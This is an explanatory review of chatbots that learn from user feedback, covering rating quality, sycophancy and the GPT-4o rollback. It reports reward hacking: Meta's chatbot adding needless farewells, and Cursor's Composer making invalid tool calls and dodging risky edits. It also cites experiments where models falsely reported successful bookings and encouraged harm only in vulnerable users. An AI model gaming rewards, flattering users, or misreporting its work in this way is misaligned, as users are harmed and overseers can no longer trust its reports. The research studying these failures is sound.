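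Current systems that train during use mostly teach habits and preferences. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on users' replies. A judge model uses each reply to rate the assistant's previous answer several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the reward. For example, if a user repeats a question, that counts against the answer.

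Some responses also contain a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses this into a hint, and the system computes how probable each token of the assistant's answer would have been if the original prompt had included the hint. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, so that next time it behaves more as if it had received the hint. Corrections are much rarer than verdicts, but they give the system information about individual tokens. Training runs on separate servers, so users do not have to wait for it.

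In the test, language models played a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The goal was for the assistant's first answer to meet the user's preference unprompted in three sessions in a row. When all three users shared one model, training reached this goal in 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that saved memories instead. When each user had a separate model, training took 15.0 sessions and both memory systems took 15.1.

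For a single user, training was no faster than keeping notes, although it kept the prompts shorter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences were related, so that progress on one helped with the others. With a shared model, one person's reactions also change the answers other people get. The test measured features such as bold text, length and warm phrases, so it doesn't show whether the grading was correct.

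In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training to the use of stored experience on longer tasks, including analysing research data and preparing spreadsheets. A simulated user with a hidden scoring guide gave each finished task one score and one comment. This makes training harder because a bad score on a single attempt gives the system little information about how to improve.

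Their method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, makes seven more attempts after the user has gone, each in a fresh copy of the original files. A frozen copy of the starting model turns the user's feedback into a scoring guide and grades the new attempts. Training makes an attempt more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the seven) / standard deviation of the seven scores

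The researchers left the user's score out of the average because the model tended to grade more generously than the user. Mixing their scores in one group would have made the user-rated attempt look worse than it was.

The table shows how many points out of 100 each method added to the unchanged model's average score over the whole series of tasks. The model was Gemma4-E4B-IT, which is small enough for users to run themselves.

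| Method | What it updates | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Weights, using seven extra attempts | +10.66 | +4.54 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights, using the original attempt | +5.63 | −0.44 |
| CASCADE | A store of successful cases | +2.49 | +0.92 |
| EvoSkill | Written instructions | −1.07 | −6.50 |

CASCADE works much like an answer store, so this is a fairly direct comparison of storage and training with the same feedback. Training did clearly better when the system could practise, and the model's average score on seven general tests barely changed. But Tan and colleagues also found that small models often fail to read or carry out the skills stored for them, so a stronger model might gain more from a store. Practice also requires seven extra attempts per task, each graded three times.

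Even when 80% of the feedback was misleading, the trained model outperformed the original after 20 training steps, because the scoring guide was also based on the task and the files. This is encouraging for tasks where a careful grader can spot a bad result. But a model that treats orange lights as a sign of overheating would probably include that in its scoring guide, particularly after a thumbs-up.

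### Should deployed systems keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that a system should never stop learning if it receives an ongoing measure of its performance and works in a world too complex to master beforehand. The world changes, partly because of the system's own actions, its operators' goals change, and situations arise that its training didn't cover. A system that has stopped learning therefore gets worse until someone notices and retrains it.

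Their examples include Cursor's code-completion tool, which updates every couple of hours, and the ride service Lyft. From 2021, Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learned continually from the outcomes of its matches. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

A system that keeps learning needs to be tested continually. Lyft alternated between algorithms in live use to measure the new one's effect before introducing it everywhere. Behdin and colleagues also recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case the learner misbehaves. They address the objection that a fixed system is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. They argue that a fixed system will degrade or need human intervention, which has its own risks. That is a good argument for updating a chatbot, but it does not show that the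 updates should happen without human approval. Monthly retraining, with tests before each release, would also limit the decline.

The argument also depends on trustworthy feedback, and Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases where it is available. They count click-through rates and accepted suggestions as reliable. A completed ride is a large part of what Lyft wants, but a thumbs-up for advice about a router shows that the customer was satisfied, which is only loosely related to whether the diagnosis was right. Even if a chatbot needs to keep adapting, it may not need to change its weights, because an answer store can be updated after every conversation. Behdin and colleagues leave open whether a limited prompt can support enough learning.

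### Store first, train later

An operator can use both methods, changing the prompt first and fine-tuning later. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that turns its failures into short written instructions, such as checking a file path before reading the file. These go into the prompt and take effect immediately. The system changes the model's weights only after it has collected enough attempts, often days later, and only when the user seems to be away, for example at night or during a meeting on their calendar.

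The system labels each attempt with the version of the instructions the assistant had at the time. When the instructions change, the system removes older attempts from the training data. Otherwise it would train the model to fix mistakes that the new instructions already prevent.

In a simulation of office work over many days, the full system raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4% to 40.6%. Instructions alone improved accuracy by at most 32% in relative terms, which would take Kimi-K2.5 to about 28%, so much of the gain came from training. The simulation used automatic checks and known correct choices to determine whether the assistant had succeeded.

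The delay would also give the operator of a chatbot that learns from ratings time to find bad answers. Liked answers could spend several weeks in the store, where customers' later questions would test them and technicians could correct or delete them. The operator would then train only on the answers that remain, preferably ones that show a good way of handling a problem and contain few facts that may change. The technician who knows what an orange light means could catch the overheating story during those weeks, while it is still easy to delete. The operator should also record which answers it used in each training run, so that if someone discovers a false one a year later, it can tell which versions of the model learned from it.

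## How well do ratings track the quality of an answer?

Whether an operator stores liked answers or trains on them, the result depends on how good the ratings are. The fullest public record of rating quality comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in August 2022. It was far weaker than current chatbots and designed for open-ended conversation, so its ratings are best treated as historical evidence. But no later data release lets outsiders check as many user ratings against a second opinion.

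### What a like was worth on BlenderBot 3

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *BlenderBot 3* that they launched their chatbot publicly because paid workers are too expensive to use at a large scale and may not talk about what ordinary users care about. They also warned that ordinary users might not be invested enough to give adequate feedback. Adults in the United States could chat with the bot on a website, rate any of its messages with a thumbs up or down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down.

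In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported collecting over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They analysed the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, in which 31% of users gave any feedback. Users liked 2.26% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2.2%. Xu and colleagues then had paid raters judge samples of the messages as good or bad, using the majority verdict of three raters for each message.

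| Users' feedback | Messages | Share that paid raters judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

A like raised the chance that a message was good by only about seven percentage points, because most messages were good anyway. Weighting each row by its number of messages gives about 4.54 good messages for every bad one. Users liked 2.05% of the good messages and 1.07% of the bad ones, so:

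odds after a like = 4.54 × (2.05 / 1.07) ≈ 8.7

Odds of 8.7 to 1 correspond to the 89.7% in the table. If the chatbot were worse or the questions harder, an equally informative like would raise the probability that an answer is good by more, but liked answers would still be less likely to be good than they are here. For example, if only half of all answers were good, about two thirds of the liked ones would be.

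By the same weighting, the raters judged about 49% of all disliked messages to be good. A dislike was still more informative than a like, because bad messages were nearly five times as likely as good ones to be disliked, while good messages were only about twice as likely as bad ones to be liked. An operator could sensibly hold back a disliked answer for review, but training a model to avoid every disliked answer would also teach it to avoid many good ones.

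Hostile users account for little of the mismatch between ratings and quality. When Xu and colleagues looked only at conversations with few offensive messages, the raters judged as good 91.7% of liked messages, 84.8% of unrated ones and 38.8% of those flagged off topic.

The raters could be wrong too. Users know what they meant to ask, so a message flagged as off topic may have missed the point in a way that an outsider can't see. The listed reasons for a bad verdict covered conversational faults, such as repetition or ignoring the previous message, but not factual error. Both users and raters could have accepted a message that was fluent but false.

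### How the noisy votes still helped

Xu and colleagues used the data to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x, after trying several methods on a smaller model. They measured how much the model's replies overlapped with replies that experts had approved or supplied. The starting model scored 16.5, and training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lowered this to 15.2.

The researchers did better by putting a reward model between the votes and the chatbot. One version, trained on 94,428 user votes, was tested on messages where three paid raters had all agreed, and it predicted their verdict 80.7% of the time. A version trained on only 22,928 verdicts from paid raters reached 88.8%, and adding a filtered set of user votes raised that to just 89.2%.

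Users' votes were still useful for training a reward model. When the reward model trained only on those votes labelled the messages, the small chatbot's overlap score was 16.8, compared with 15.2 when the raw votes served as labels. This is probably because a reward model learns what liked messages have in common, so individual careless clicks matter less. It can also label the messages that nobody rated, which were more than 95% of the total. The score reached 17.5 with the reward model that had also learned from paid raters, and 17.8 after a second round of training.

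The team trained the full-sized chatbot in three rounds, each time making messages that the reward model approved more likely and the others less likely. Paid raters then judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. This test somewhat favoured the new version, because the reward model had learned from the same kind of raters. But members of the public also rated the new version higher. In a trial of 957 conversations, they liked 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% of the original's, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

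A rating loop can improve a chatbot even when single votes are unreliable. In this case, the public supplied realistic conversations and a weak signal of quality, while paid raters supplied most of the judgment about quality. An operator who copied the method without the paid raters should expect a smaller gain.

### Learning from what users write

Later research has turned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to users' next messages, which are far more plentiful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations from two public collections. More than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

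The feedback was hard to use, since GPT-4o-mini correctly sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither only 55.4% of the time, and any automatic system would therefore start from faulty labels. Liu and colleagues then trained two small models with KTO, which learns from single good or bad verdicts. With data from the WildChat collection, the weaker model, Mistral-7B, improved from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. The stronger model, Vicuna-7b, barely improved on MT-Bench (from 6.09 to 6.15) and got worse on WildBench, a set of longer, real requests (from 26.0 to 24.3).

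Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised answer using the user's complaint, then trained Vicuna on the rewrites. Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench than when it was trained on fresh answers written without the complaint (6.86 versus 6.38), but lower on WildBench (23.4 versus 28.0). The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow clear instructions less closely.

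Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They planted errors in 500 good answers in four ways and asked models to revise them. A large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% when a comment explained how to fix the error. A small model's rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the feedback raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

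They also varied how much detail the comment gave. The large model fixed 3.4 percentage points more errors when told only that something was wrong, and 9.3 points more when given a full explanation. For the small model, the gains were 10.3 and 31.6 points. A correct thumbs down without a comment would presumably help about as much as being told only that something was wrong.

They blame the earlier disappointing result on the judges. They selected cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. For the large model's revisions of real conversations, the judge chose the fixed one just 34% of the time. It tended to favour changes of style over substance. Liu and colleagues had relied on automatic judges throughout, so this could explain part of their result.

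The argument is strongest for the planted errors, where human checkers mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether an error was fixed. On the real conversations, agreement was weak (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revision rather than training. Their result supports reading complaints closely, but it gives an operator who has only likes little reason for confidence.

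### Few votes, from unusual voters

Votes can mislead because few people vote, those who do differ from those who don't, many users cannot check the answer, and people treat pleasantness as quality. Collecting more votes solves only the first problem.

The scarcity of votes is still a serious obstacle. If an operator admits an answer after five votes, the chatbot would have to show the same answer about 110 times at BlenderBot 3's rate of about 4.5 votes per 100 messages, and over 800 times at the rate on Cider Chat, the assistant for software developers. Chatbots normally write each answer afresh, so most answers appear once and get one vote or none. The operator would have to group similar answers and pool their votes, but answers with similar wording can differ in an important detail, such as the model of router.

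Several votes provide much stronger evidence than one if voters err independently. If each like multiplied the odds that an answer is good by as much as it did on BlenderBot 3, five likes would raise those odds from 4.5:1 to more than 100:1. But users often make the same mistake for the same reason, so five customers who all believe that their router overheated provide hardly more evidence than one.

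Who votes matters as much as how many people vote. Liu and colleagues found that in WildChat, where people used GPT models for free for everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality. In their other collection, LMSYS, which came from a site where visitors test and compare chatbots, such requests had the lowest. Many of those visitors were trying to talk the model into breaking its safety rules, and they praised it when it complied. Their praise was honest in that they got the answer they wanted, but an operator would not want more answers like it.

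The mix of voters can also change while the chatbot stays the same, or because it improves. *Who's in Charge?* points out that as a model makes fewer basic errors, users may complain about them less, leaving other kinds of conversation overrepresented in the ratings. The share of thumbs up could then rise because different people are voting.

Some feedback is right only for the user who gives it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model classified only 47.9% of the critical feedback in the real conversations they studied as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications. The rest could improve one person's answers but would distort a shared answer store.

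### Answers that users cannot check

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not recognise a bad one. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the model for failures. *Who's in Charge?* analyses more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude and suggests that real users do something similar.

Researchers used an automatic classifier to find conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect the user's own values. In one pattern, the chatbot agreed that a user was the target of organised stalking. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief.

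The pattern reversed when users had seen the consequences. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot drafted, then came back and said they regretted it. Conversations with signs of such actions had a much lower share of thumbs up than average. People can evidently rate advice harshly once they know how it turned out, but they give most ratings before then.

This comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who find a chatbot convincing may also be more likely to give a thumbs up to anything it writes.

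Users may also mark down an answer because it contradicts what they already believe. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a study of novices solving technical problems with a chatbot. One participant rated the bot's reliability as low because it had blamed overfitting, a common fault in machine learning, and the participant still thought that "overfitting may not be the problem".

Even paid annotators can struggle to judge the quality of an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues employed two, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, and still found it too hard to have people compare pairs of long answers in full. A customer who spends ten seconds on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is unlikely to do better.

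### Pleasant answers

Even users who understand an answer may rate it by how it makes them feel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, in the place of someone the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or critical.

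Participants rated the flattering responses about 9 to 15% higher in quality, or roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. In the live chats, people who talked to the flattering bot were also 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many described a flattering bot as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently did not notice that they were rewarding agreement.

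The experiments compared approval with disapproval but included no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help to separate the two. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth got no instructions beyond the task. About 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version each. Another 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

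In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Extra flattery brought no significant gain over the ordinary version, perhaps because that version already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

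These participants were discussing opinions and drafts, so they did not rate a false answer above a true one. They penalised a manner that goes with staying accurate when a user pushes back. The harm to them was also hard to see, because the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. But this preference is worrying for a chatbot that learns from ratings, because votes would favour the version that gives way when a user insists on a mistake. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

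People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large effect. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, users rated the less sycophantic bot higher for offering alternative ideas and helping them improve. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines all these judgments into a single rating.

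### Which ratings to trust

Ratings are most trustworthy when users know the subject or have seen the result before they vote. A programmer who has run the suggested code knows whether it works, though perhaps not whether it is secure. Users are also the best judges of their own preferences, such as how long an explanation should be or whether the tone suits a letter. Ratings based on these preferences belong in a personal profile more than in a shared store.

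Likes are least reliable for medical, legal and financial advice that the user cannot check, and for questions about whether the user was right in an argument. They are moderately reliable for explanations for beginners, because a beginner can usefully report that an explanation was clear but not that it was correct.

An operator can get more trustworthy ratings on some questions by asking for them later and asking something specific. For a router problem, the reply to "Is your internet working today?" is better evidence than a thumb clicked as soon as the answer appears. Even this would not catch the false overheating story, because the customer would truthfully report that the internet was working. To catch it, the operator would have to compare the customer's report with the log of faults on the line.

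## What does a model learn when it is trained to win ratings?

Training on ratings can make a chatbot worse even when users rate honestly. Users rate the answers it gives now, but training changes those answers, and the new ones may be the kind that people overrate. The result is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what its developers wanted to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts sycophancy as one form of reward hacking, because the model exploits the association between agreement and high scores in its training data.

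### How training amplifies a small flaw

Suppose that one in ten of the internet provider's answers simply accepts the customer's own explanation of a fault, while the other nine check it. Customers like agreement, so a reward model trained on their ratings gives every agreeing answer one point more than every checking answer. The chatbot then trains for higher scores, with the usual penalty β · s(y) for drifting from its starting point. The ideal result of that training has a simple form:

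p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's old probability p₀ by a factor that grows exponentially with its score r, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 10% to 23%. If the developer loosens the penalty by lowering β, while the customers and the reward model stay the same, the share reaches 45% at β = 0.5 and 86% at β = 0.25.

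Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the change for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't:

change in share = q · (1 − q) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here q is the share of answers that show the behaviour before training, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ is the average over the rest. The exponential gives the highest scores the most weight, so agreement can spread even if the typical agreeing answer scores worse than the typical checking one, as long as a few agreeing answers score extremely well. If a model almost always gets the facts right whatever the user believes, its q for false claims is near 0, and training has little to amplify unless the pressure is strong.

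Developers can also generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If 10% of a model's answers agree with the user, and those answers always outscore the others, developers will keep an agreeing answer 34% of the time when they generate four answers and 97% of the time when they generate 32.

Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation amplifies a bias in the scores but does not create it. Much therefore depends on how strongly people prefer agreement, and the newest evidence suggests a weaker preference than many researchers assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far answers in three collections of human preferences validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share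 in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, and only 1.5 in a collection from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

Much of the preference for validation was also reasonable. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it by 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. But they favoured it by 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, while the annotators in the five-country collection slightly preferred the less validating answer. Arena voters are probably the closest of the three groups to people who click thumbs up or down in a chatbot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding even deserved agreement could cause trouble, because the model may learn a broader link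 between agreement and reward.

A reward model trained on more than raw user feedback may not push a chatbot in this direction. *Who's in Charge?* tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Researchers generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into reinforcing false beliefs or making personal decisions for the user, then selected the answer the reward model scored highest. The share of harmful answers selected changed little as the number of answers to choose from grew. This reward model therefore neither strongly encouraged the problem, as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have done, nor corrected it.

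### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn Love Reactions, which are hearts that users can add to a message by pressing and holding it. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to continued use. Among new users, giving hearts to 10 percentage points more of the first day's messages was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

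They trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using a million messages, a tenth of which had one. Given a message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. The team concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

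The chatbot then trained on three rewards at once. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 across the three versions. The system wrote four answers to each prompt and trained on the one it scored highest. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
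|---|---|---|---|
| Love Reactions in live use | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. With the lower weight, the increase was 97 per million, with a 95% interval from 7 to 187. The answers became more cheerful but not longer, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

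The farewells came from a pattern in the training data. Users tend to give a heart as they leave a conversation they enjoyed, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The farewells did little to make those conversations pleasant, but the reward model could learn only that hearts and farewells went together, so training against it produced more farewells. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye turn after turn.

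Han and colleagues reported no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, but the share of responses containing "bye" nearly tripled at that weight too. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. That may suit a friendly chat, but a support chatbot that stops asking which router a customer has will give worse advice.

The reward model was roughly right about how many more hearts users would give. Its average score rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, both within the margin of error of the actual rise in hearts. Predicting hearts better would not necessarily have helped, because hearts measure warmth much better than usefulness. It is unclear from the overall rise, though, whether the needless farewells earned any hearts.

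Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. They expect the helpfulness model to score a goodbye well at the natural end of a conversation and poorly in the middle, but they left testing this to later work. In their trial, they limited the damage by trying several weights and keeping the lower one.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

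The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the system used memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once combined with the others. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The episode is therefore evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they would have contributed alone.

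An invented example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can combine in this way. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain answer on the primary signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its combined score is 0.1 lower, so training discourages flattery. Moving 0.02 of the weight from the primary signal to thumbs narrows the gap to 0.04, and a test would find nothing wrong. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer 0.02 ahead, so training now encourages flattery.

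Memory could also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the later tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests that were required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such live comparisons count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings had also helped train the model, so a bias towards agreeable answers would have raised its reward in training and then its results in the live comparison.

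A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because users had responded well. It later said this decision was "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not working as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the change took effect quickly. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

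OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to stop a launch even when live comparisons look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and to give more weight to the judgment of people who try the model by hand. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

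A year later, OpenAI described another reward with unintended effects, though this one did not come from users' ratings. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing number of goblins and gremlins in the metaphors of OpenAI's models to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for that personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned these creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

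The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where it grew by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI explains that a rewarded habit can appear in model-written examples that developers later use for fine-tuning, which strengthens it further. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. The goblins were mostly harmless, but a habit of agreeing with users could spread in the same way from companionship chats, where people welcome warmth, to questions about medicines.

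### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of the programmers who use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. It collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Automated tests then check for serious declines, and Cursor releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

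The speed is meant to ensure that nearly all the training examples come from the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues say older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, they need large batches because individual reactions are noisy.

In a live comparison, this training raised the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner. The gains are modest, but an edit counted only if users kept the code, which is a stricter test than a heart. Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways the model exploited the rewards.

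One involved tool calls, the requests a model makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Ordinary attempts at hard tasks often failed, and training made them less likely. Attempts with an invalid call were never penalized, so the model could avoid the penalty for failing a hard task by making one. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

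The other involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write, so Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, since programmers often leave out something important, but the reward never penalised asking too many. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

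This second case also makes the headline result harder to interpret. If Cursor measures kept edits as a share of the edits Composer makes, avoiding difficult edits would raise the figure without improving any code. An operator would also need to track the number of completed tasks.

Cursor reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, also showed unexpected reward hacking on artificial tasks, where the rewards come from software tests rather than live users.

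### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

The most alarming results come from older experiments without real users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the method that needs only single verdicts, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

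They chose four situations in which a user might reward a bad answer:

- A person talks to a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as returning to drugs, and rewards encouragement.
- A customer asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails, and the customer cannot see the error.
- Someone asks whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it at first if the chatbot tips the decision that way.
- A user asks about politics and rewards agreement.

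Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use. In the booking setting, it falsely reported success or tried to talk the customer out of the trip. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved the same way, which suggests that the feedback caused the behaviour, not a quirk of one small model.

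Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated therapy clients resistant to this kind of influence. Only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, and their descriptions included traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while responding properly to nearly everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so any detail that separates the two groups may be enough for the model to learn to treat them differently.

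The reward leads to this behavior because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, while cautioning everyone would lose that of the 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart scores highest by treating them differently.

The researchers tried two remedies during training. One was to add examples from standard safety datasets, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem before. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently from the original.

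The other remedy was to have a second language model, the judge, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer customers away from booking, which the judge did not detect. In the therapy and political settings, the judge detected most of the harm but left in borderline conversations, and training on these was enough to teach the chatbot harmful behaviour that the judge would have rejected.

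All these results depended on users the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the setting with harmful decisions was unrealistic. The models were also far weaker than current ones. The experiments show what models can learn from exploitable feedback, but they don't establish how common such feedback is among real people.

Later work with real data fills part of that gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, severe cases in which Claude could distort a user's view of reality occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the risk was higher under some conditions, including heavy reliance and personal crises. Vulnerable users are therefore a small group that a model could, in principle, recognise from the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models already adjust to such cues without training on the user's ratings, though they do not always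 respond to the right person. Conversation history from a different persona also increased inappropriate agreement, while long analytical text with no persona slightly reduced it.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

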